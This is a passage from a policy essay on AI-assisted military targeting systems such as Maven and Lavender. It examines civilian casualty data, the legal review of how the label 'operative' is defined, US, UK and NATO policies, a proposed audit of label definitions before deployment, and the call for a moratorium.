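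To isolate Maven's effect, researchers would have to compare strikes with and without it under the same rules. They can't do this because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Bot Mutiny quotes Shabibi conceding that this makes it almost impossible to draw significant conclusions about the role of AI.

Shabibi also writes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair answer to advocates who claim that it did, but these counts could not have shown a modest benefit even if there was one. Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, which the counts neither confirm nor refute.

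Even a complete count of civilian deaths would test a label only indirectly. Deaths can rise because a force drops larger bombs on correctly identified fighters, or fall because it attacks wrongly listed men when they are alone.

The comparison would be harder to repeat today. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, though it still publishes a count of its strikes.

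### The Israeli count of fighters killed

+972 Magazine and its partners ran a different check, using totals they obtained from an Israeli military intelligence database of 47,653 named operatives. As of May 2025, the army believed it had killed about 8,900 of them, 7,330 certainly and 1,570 probably. Gaza's health ministry had counted 53,000 deaths by then. If the ministry's count includes all 8,900, named operatives made up 17 percent of the dead. The journalists concluded that at least 83 percent were civilians, or 86 percent if only the certain deaths are counted as operatives.

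Inferring "civilian" from "not a named operative" is weak because it puts everyone whom analysts could not identify into one category, much as American officials reportedly counted unidentified men as combatants. The investigation's own sources said that the database omits fighters whom the army could not name and people who fought without belonging to either group. The headline's "at least" is therefore too strong. However, the ministry's total is probably also too low, and additional deaths could raise the civilian share.

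Still, only a very large number of unidentified fighters would change the general picture. In 2024, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu claimed that about one civilian had died for every militant. For that ratio to hold, the 53,000 dead would have to include 17,600 unidentified fighters, about twice as many as the army could name.

The database also tests the army's own label for the dead. Late in 2024 its Southern Command estimated that about 17,000 militants had been killed, but it had no list of names. An official security source said that such early figures relied largely on officers' testimony. The database's person-by-person count was barely half as high, although it covered several more months. Two measures of the same thing by the same army should not differ so much, so at least one lacks convergent validity. The database's count deserves more trust because it has a name for each death.

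Hamas and Islamic Jihad officials told the Palestinian analyst Muhammad Shehada that about 6,500 of their members, including members of the political wing, had been killed by December 2024. This figure is much closer to the database's than to the Southern Command's estimate, even though the groups may want to understate their losses and the army to overstate its successes.

The army confirmed that the database exists. Its first reply to the journalists did not dispute their findings, but three weeks later it called the figures incorrect without explaining why. Other outlets carried the story. DW's *Israeli data shows civilians make up at least 83% of Gaza dead* (2025), for example, reports the same investigation and does not confirm it independently.

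None of these figures measures how well Lavender worked. The 44,100 dead not named in the database could include people Lavender wrongly listed as operatives, bystanders killed in attacks on real fighters, and people killed in operations unrelated to Lavender. Testing the label would require comparing the database with Lavender's list name by name, and even a match would show only that a person belonged to a military wing, not that he had a combat role.

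### Can testing legitimize a bad category?

A force could define "power targets" precisely, train its analysts until they agreed on nearly every building, and report a kappa of 0.9. That figure might make an unlawful category look scientific. Jacobs and Wallach see a similar danger in their own field, where people may adopt a system without examining it once someone has labeled it "fair." Coston and colleagues criticize checklists of steps to complete before release, because these are written on the assumption that the system will be released. They place their work in a tradition of "technology refusal," whose supporters argue that it is sometimes better not to build a system. Suchman's criticism of automated targeting is close to this position.

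A validity test can lead to a label being rejected. Unlike a reliability test, a test of content validity could have ruled out power targets, because the law of war does not allow forces to attack a building in order to shock the population. A test of consequential validity can rule out a label even when it works exactly as its designers intended. Coston and colleagues would have developers first ask whether an algorithm is appropriate in that setting at all.

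This answers the objection only if somebody has the power to act on a bad result. Testers who arrive after a force has bought the software and trained its staff will face pressure to recommend small repairs. An army could reduce that pressure by writing down in advance which findings would end the project, such as lawyers rejecting more than a set share of the sampled names.

Armed forces already sort people into categories like "operative," and they are unlikely to stop because critics refuse to test the labels. Without a test against a second label, neither commanders nor critics could tell how many of the people listed are lawful targets.

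## Reviewing and contesting a definition before deployment

Lawyers can reject a label definition only if they see it while there is still time to change it. Most rules that might require showing it to them apply to new weapons or to particular attacks. A label definition is neither, since it cannot injure anyone by itself and officials may settle it years before anyone plans a strike.

### Weapons reviews and the duty to verify

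Article 36 of Protocol I applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare." The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not bind the United States or Israel, which never joined the protocol, but American policy separately requires legal reviews of weapons. The directive behind that policy dates from 2020 and was still in force in mid-August 2026, according to the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of Pentagon directives. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.)

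Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers target recommendation systems. Some argue that software that only informs a human is no more a weapon than a map is, and that a rule covering everything a commander consults would require legal review of even spreadsheets. Others argue that "means or method" must cover more than weapons, or the words would add nothing, and that a system that nominates people for attack is at least part of a method because it shapes how a force fights. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued for similar reasons that states should review AI decision support systems under the article.

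The case for review gets stronger as humans contribute less to the decision. A system is largely how the force picks its targets if officers approve names after 20 seconds, but it is closer to a search engine if analysts build a new case against each person. But practice can change after a review. Lavender would be a database as the IDF describes it and a method of warfare as the officers do, and a reviewer who had accepted the IDF's description before the war would have had no reason to look again two weeks into the war. Reviewing every system designed to nominate people would be safer, however its users promise to treat the results.

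Even a state that reviews such software may never look at its label definitions. Reviewers consider how the state expects to use a system, and a force can use nearly any software lawfully. They will probably approve a tool if the review file says only that it "identifies members of hostile groups." But if the file also lists who the label covers, and the list includes rescue workers, they will have to object, because normal use of the system would lead to unlawful attacks. The contents of the file therefore matter more than whether the state classifies the software as a means of warfare.

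Article 57, which contains the duty to verify targets, applies whether or not the software is a weapon. It also requires care in choosing the means and methods of an attack. But it binds only "those who plan or decide upon an attack." That excludes a technician who chose training examples two years earlier, and the commander who planned and decided upon the attack may never have seen the definition. The duty to verify still applies indirectly to the definition, because a commander who relies on a label he knows includes clerks has not verified that a man is a fighter.

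Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that systems must be tested before first use, because nobody can verify targets or limit civilian harm without being able to foresee how a system will perform. The argument is weaker for software in general, since some faults appear only in combat, but it is persuasive for label definitions, because anyone can discover that a definition includes clerks by reading it.

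### American, British and NATO policies

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires realistic testing, and three senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and three must approve them before fielding. It does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems," which seems to exclude software that only supplies a list of targets. If officials treated a recommendation system as part of a weapon, it would probably count as semi-autonomous because a human selects each target, and semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. Breaking Defense reports that as of 2019 the Pentagon had not required any weapon to undergo that review.

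Two parts of the directive would be useful if they applied. Officials must repeat the senior review when a weapon's algorithms or "intended target sets" change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Widening a target set from senior commanders to every member of a group would be such a change. The directive also incorporates the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for auditable data sources, design procedures and documentation. A label definition is part of a design procedure, but the principle does not require anyone to write the definition down and give it to a lawyer.

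In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The 2023 version was still on the official list in mid-August, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met its early September deadline. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for updating the directive's definitions of autonomy without replacing them. Better definitions of autonomy would not help with labels if the directive still excluded software that is not part of a weapon.

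NSPM-11 also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security. The accompanying framework had treated AI as "high-impact" if it classified someone as a known or suspected terrorist to inform decisions about that person's safety or liberty. Agencies had to assess the risks of such uses beforehand. These provisions came closer to a rule about labels for people than anything in Directive 3000.09.

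The Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, released in November 2023, guides a development team through a project's aims, risks, testing and monitoring. A team could record its label definition there, along with its data and intended uses. But the toolkit is voluntary, and it is general enough to cover software that predicts engine failures, so a team cannot use it to decide whether "operative" includes an armed group's accountant.

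Britain's main policy is JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It applies to AI across defense, while the American directive applies only to weapons. It makes senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the ministry and requires projects to assess ethical risks and keep records. A reviewer could raise an overbroad definition of "operative" as an ethical risk, but would have to think of it without prompting, because the requirements are written for AI in general.

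In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, accountability, traceability, reliability, governability and the reduction of bias. All six would support inspecting label definitions, but they are political commitments. Each member interprets "lawfulness" under its own legal obligations, so allies that endorse the same principle could still disagree about whether a cook is a lawful target.

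### Bills in Congress and cuts at the Pentagon

The House version of the 2027 defense bill would extend Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, to AI that supports or materially influences decisions about force, including target development and engagement recommendations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change."

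Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) explains that the Senate version would require a review of military AI used in targeting, including the risk to "nontargets," and an updated legal review before fielding. Neither version was law when the article appeared in the summer, and votes on a compromise were then expected in December or January. The article also compares six separate Senate bills and finds that none systematically requires an assessment of the effects on civilians before deployment.

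One of the six, from Senator Elissa Slotkin, would let the defense secretary waive a ban on certain autonomous weapons if, among other conditions, the system made no more errors than trained human operators. If the software and the operators both follow a definition that wrongly includes police officers, this comparison would not reveal the error in the definition.

Any new review would also need staff. After 2022 the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm. Crootof writes that under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth the department scrapped the policies, eliminated the positions and shut the institutions. Just Security describes the policies as intact on paper but with drastically smaller resources. An office can exist in law with few people in it, which helps explain why these accounts differ. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* cites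 an unnamed official as saying that the administration wanted to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence but needed Congress to repeal the law that requires it.

Independent testing has shrunk too. Under Directive 3000.09, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether certain weapons have passed realistic tests. In a May 2025 memo, Hegseth ordered that office to cut its staff roughly in half, to 46. Fewer people than planned now enforce the remaining rules, while the Pentagon's use of targeting software has grown quickly.

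### An audit before deployment

None of these policies contains a procedure for auditing a label definition. An armed force could assemble one from existing proposals and methods, most of them designed for other purposes.

The audit would start with a record signed by a named official and a named lawyer, because otherwise everyone involved could say that the definition was already in the database. The record would state whom the label covers and excludes, the legal basis for that choice, and which alternatives officials rejected and why. Bowker and Star's advice to preserve traces of how people made a classification and the Pentagon's principle of traceability both support this step. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require documentation and audit mechanisms for high-consequence military AI. Applying these ideas to a label definition is an inference, as is the requirement for the two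 signatures.

Before any training, lawyers would decide a pilot round of hard cases, and their answers would bind the technicians. The pilot round comes from labeling research, while the use of lawyers and the binding answers are inferences. Some of the cases could come from real incidents. According to Just Security, an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into his car, along with nine other civilians. In November 2023 an Israeli missile killed a grandmother and her three granddaughters, who had also been handling water jugs. A label such as "moving weapons" therefore needs a rule for someone who loads heavy containers into a car when nobody can see what the containers hold. If the lawyers cannot agree, their disagreement should go on record, and the technicians should leave such cases out of the label.

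People outside the development team would then relabel a sample of the training examples using only the signed record. Independent relabeling is standard in research, but here it would also show whether the technicians used the definition that the official signed. Suppose the outsiders reject 60 of 300 examples, and 48 of those 60 are people who worked for the same ministry. Carelessness would not produce that pattern, so the technicians were probably following an unwritten rule that included the ministry's staff, as the source who worked with Lavender's data team described.

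Next, the technicians would compare the lists the program produces under the chosen definition and under at least one rejected alternative, adapting the method Watson-Daniels and colleagues used on hospital data. The official who signed the record would see the result, and lawyers would examine a sample of the people who appear on only one list. The audit team would have to keep the names away from anyone planning attacks, because otherwise someone could be killed as a result of testing a definition that officials later reject.

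If the definition passes, the record would get an expiry date. NSPM-11 requires an annual review of Directive 3000.09, which is a precedent for policies, but the need for a fixed date on a label definition is an inference from cases such as Minab. A definition can go out of date even when every record is current. For example, an armed group may disband its military wing, or a police force that stayed out of the war may start fighting in it.

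The last step is a new review whenever the definition or the threshold changes. Directive 3000.09 has such a rule for weapons, and 2006 Red Cross guidance recommends a new legal review when a state modifies a weapon it has already reviewed. Extending the rule to thresholds and training examples is an inference, as is any figure for how large a change should trigger a review. If the trigger is a change that lengthens the list by 5 percent, ten updates that each lengthen it by 4 percent would make it 48 percent longer without a review. The force should therefore compare each new list with the last one that lawyers reviewed, not with the previous version.

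The audit's effectiveness would depend on how much authority the auditors have. If they report to the officer who needs more targets, they will have trouble blocking a label. They should be able to suspend one until a more senior official overrules them in writing.

### Who can object

The people who best understand a label definition are usually the least free to discuss it. Ashley Deeks, a law professor who has advised the White House on national security law, describes the wider problem in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*. Even the users of an AI system may not understand how it reaches its results, and the agency that uses it works in secret. Fixing one without the other would not be enough, because a public description of the software leaves out the secret definition, and an official with access to every document may still be unable to tell what the program learned.

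In an earlier article, *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020), Deeks argued that Congress, the courts and leakers are limited checks on secret programs. She pointed to technology companies, state and local governments and foreign allies as additional checks, because they sometimes know about a program and have something the government needs. Her argument suggests judging each possible objector by whether they can see the definition and whether they can make the government respond.

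Military lawyers can usually get access to the definition if they know to ask for it, but they can only advise the commanders who make the decisions. They also tend to see one proposed strike at a time, when the label already looks like a fact about the target. A lawyer who objects that a particular man is only a clerk may save him, but the system will go on listing other clerks as targets. The signed record would let lawyers object to the definition itself.

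Analysts see the results every day and may be the first to notice that the lists include many ambulance drivers. They need somewhere to report such problems, as shown by the note about the school in Minab that went unread. Their reports should go to the auditors as well as the team that built the software, and the auditors should have to respond within a set time.

Legislators can demand documents and withhold money, but they have to know what to ask for. In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego sent Hegseth more than half a dozen questions about the revision of Directive 3000.09 and gave him two weeks to answer, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The letter (Gallego, 2026) covers both weapons and targeting recommendations from decision support systems. Gallego told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*,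 that he did not want the department to move so fast that it failed to consider the consequences. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposes further questions about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. A committee would learn the most by requesting the definition itself and the alternatives that officials rejected, because officials can answer a general question about safeguards without giving specifics.

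Deeks has also suggested that Congress regulate high-risk national security AI somewhat as it regulates covert action, where the president has to approve an operation in writing and notify the intelligence committees. A similar rule for labels that mark people as targets would let a few legislators see the definition without making it public. They would still need staff who could understand it, and members who object to a secret program often cannot explain why in public.

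Allies have more influence than they may realize. NATO has its own version of Maven, and its members share intelligence. If Britain received a target list compiled under a broad reading of the American test, British officers could not simply adopt the label, because Britain has accepted Protocol I and must apply its own view of who is a civilian. Britain could ask to see the definition before using the list or supplying intelligence for it. Small allies that depend on American intelligence will find it harder to make that request.

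Vendors can refuse to sell, but the government may penalize them for it. Just Security and The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* report that Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The government refused and designated the company a supply chain risk. A federal court in California found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August 2026, but an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

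Since June, vendors have had even less room to object. The Next Web reports that NSPM-11 bars a company from withdrawing a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A vendor's best chance to ask about label definitions therefore comes before it signs. Few have much reason to ask, because contractors, as Crootof points out, gain by talking up their products and do not bear the cost of defects. The supplier of a general language model may also not know what a customer's labels mean, though a contractor that prepares the training examples does.

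Outside experts can rarely see a definition, but they can say publicly which categories would be unlawful. On September 16, 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that holds hearings but does not write laws, heard witnesses from groups including Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists decision support systems among its subjects. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Experts with security clearances could do more, such as answering the hard cases separately from the government's lawyers.

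The people most affected have almost no way to object before deployment. A resident of a war zone cannot appeal against a score he doesn't know about. But someone can contest a category without knowing who is in it. The two human rights organizations that challenged Israel's targeted killings, for example, got a ruling that selling food to fighters does not count as taking a direct part in hostilities. Their case took nearly five years and depended on a court willing to hear it. An auditor could involve affected communities earlier by asking people from the region, including refugees, about hard cases such as who carries a rifle and why.

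After an attack, survivors need a way to make a claim. Human Rights Watch wants states to provide accessible remedies for harm involving military AI, and Crootof has long argued for compensating civilians harmed by wartime accidents even when nobody committed a crime. Compensation comes too late to protect people already attacked, but if half of the successful claims concerned ambulance crews, officials would have strong evidence that the label was flawed.

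### Speed, secrecy and the commander's judgment

Even rushed projects have time to audit a definition before deployment. Many officers would say that an audit is too slow for war, because an enemy adapts within weeks and a new armed group can appear before the lawyers have finished with the old one. That objection is serious for checks on each target, but a force writes a definition once and then applies it to thousands of people. In a hypothetical audit, two lawyers each spend an hour on each of 50 hard cases, two outsiders each spend 15 minutes relabeling each of 500 examples, and two more lawyers each spend two hours on each of 100 sampled files. This takes 750 hours, or a little over three weeks for six people working full time. By comparison, Human Rights Watch notes that the British army deployed a prototype of its ASGARD targeting system, which is meant to cut targeting from hours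 or days to minutes, about four months after signing the contract.

A sudden war leaves little time for review. The Israeli military reportedly widened the term "human target" soon after October 7, 2023, too soon for an audit lasting several weeks to come first. A force in that position could use a narrow provisional definition, for example one limited to people with a known combat role, that expires after 30 days unless lawyers have reviewed it. Directive 3000.09 already has a comparable exception. The deputy defense secretary can waive most of the senior review "in cases of urgent military need," as Breaking Defense reports. A waiver for a definition should also have an end date so that the emergency version does not become permanent.

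Human Rights Watch also replies that a force cannot create time pressure and then use it to excuse skipping precautions. This is convincing when commanders choose the pace, as in an air campaign planned for months, but less so when the enemy sets it. The briefing accepts that what is feasible depends on the circumstances.

Careful review may also make a force more effective. Crootof cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. As special operations forces harmed fewer civilians per mission, more of their missions succeeded. Better intelligence could explain both trends, so this does not prove that caution caused the success, but it does not support the idea that protecting civilians makes missions less successful.

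Disclosing a definition raises the worry that fighters will learn how to stay outside it. Whether they can depends on what the force discloses. If an army reveals that its software gives weight to frequent changes of phone, fighters will keep their phones. But they learn little they can use from being told only that "operative" means someone with a lasting combat role, because they would have to stop fighting to stop meeting it. Crootof describes a test in which eight Marines evaded a system trained to detect Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree. All eight still fit the definition of a Marine and had only hidden the features the system used to detect them.

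Governments have also published much of this already. The Pentagon's law of war manual gives a test for membership in an armed group and lists signs of it. It is hard to see why a one-page definition that follows the manual should be more secret than the manual. A definition that departs from the manual would be embarrassing to publish, but that is a poor reason to keep it secret.

Some secrecy is justified. Publishing a definition that names a training camp would reveal to the armed group that the army had found the camp, and publishing one that excludes cooks would give captured gunmen a reason to claim they were cooks. A force could publish the general rule and show the details only to inspectors with security clearances. It would need inspectors anyway, because practice can differ from the published rule, as American officials' accounts of drone strikes suggested.

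Commanders also have a legitimate claim to discretion. The law of war leaves many decisions to their judgment because no general rule can anticipate the conditions in every village. Police may fight alongside an armed group in one province and only direct traffic in the next. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI planning tools need congressional oversight, but he warned that controls could constrain AI unnecessarily and that officials might be slow to loosen them as the technology improves.

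An unexamined definition, however, takes discretion away from commanders. When a technician decides that all police officers are operatives, the commander receives a list that already reflects that judgment, and he may not know that anyone made it. A signed record would show him what he is approving. He could still attack fewer people than the label allows. He could also request and sign a broader local version for one province if the lawyers agreed it was lawful, so he would lose only the ability to widen a category anonymously.

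### The call for a moratorium

Human Rights Watch thinks better procedures will come too late. In its June 2026 briefing, written for talks at the United Nations in Geneva, it joined the Stop Killer Robots campaign in calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions." The moratorium would last until states stopped using unreliable data and data gathered in violation of human rights, kept the speed and scale of operations within what human users can handle, and made systems predictable, explainable and traceable.

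The main argument for a moratorium is that armed forces are putting systems into use before anyone can test them reliably, so in practice the battlefield has become the testing ground. The early record gives this some support. In early tests, Maven identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow, according to Just Security. Maven has changed a great deal since then, so those figures don't show how well it performs today, but they do show that a military can see promise in a tool long before it is as good as the people it assists. A moratorium would also give governments a reason to finish their reviews, which they don't have while they can use the systems without finishing them.

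One can argue against a moratorium on the grounds that the problem lies in the definitions, which a force would keep even if it switched off its software. Crootof does not discuss the proposal, but her criticism of the Pentagon's targeting process would apply with or without AI. The clerks in South Vietnam had no AI when they recorded medical workers under the same heading as guerrillas. Human analysts working from an overbroad definition would list the same kinds of people, though their lists would be shorter and so lead to fewer wrongful deaths.

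A general moratorium would also suspend uses that protect civilians, such as software that detects a new playground beside a barracks. The words "as the basis for" might exempt such a tool, but they might equally exempt Lavender, which the IDF says is never the basis for a decision to attack. Because the software is secret, states could not easily confirm that their rivals had stopped using it. This will make governments reluctant to join, though it matters less than it seems, because the duty to spare civilians does not depend on whether the enemy observes it.

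A system could also meet the proposed conditions of predictability, explainability and close human control, and still list clerks as targets because its definition includes them. Of the proposed conditions, traceability comes closest to solving this problem, if it covers who wrote the definition and why.

A narrower suspension would fit the evidence better. States could stop using any label that marks people as targets until its definition had passed an audit, but keep using software that finds missile launchers, whose definition few people dispute. This would restrict the labels with the greatest risk of specification error. Meanwhile, forces would have to identify people more slowly, as Israel's reportedly did in earlier wars. A force with a sound definition could end the suspension within weeks by showing the definition to the auditors.
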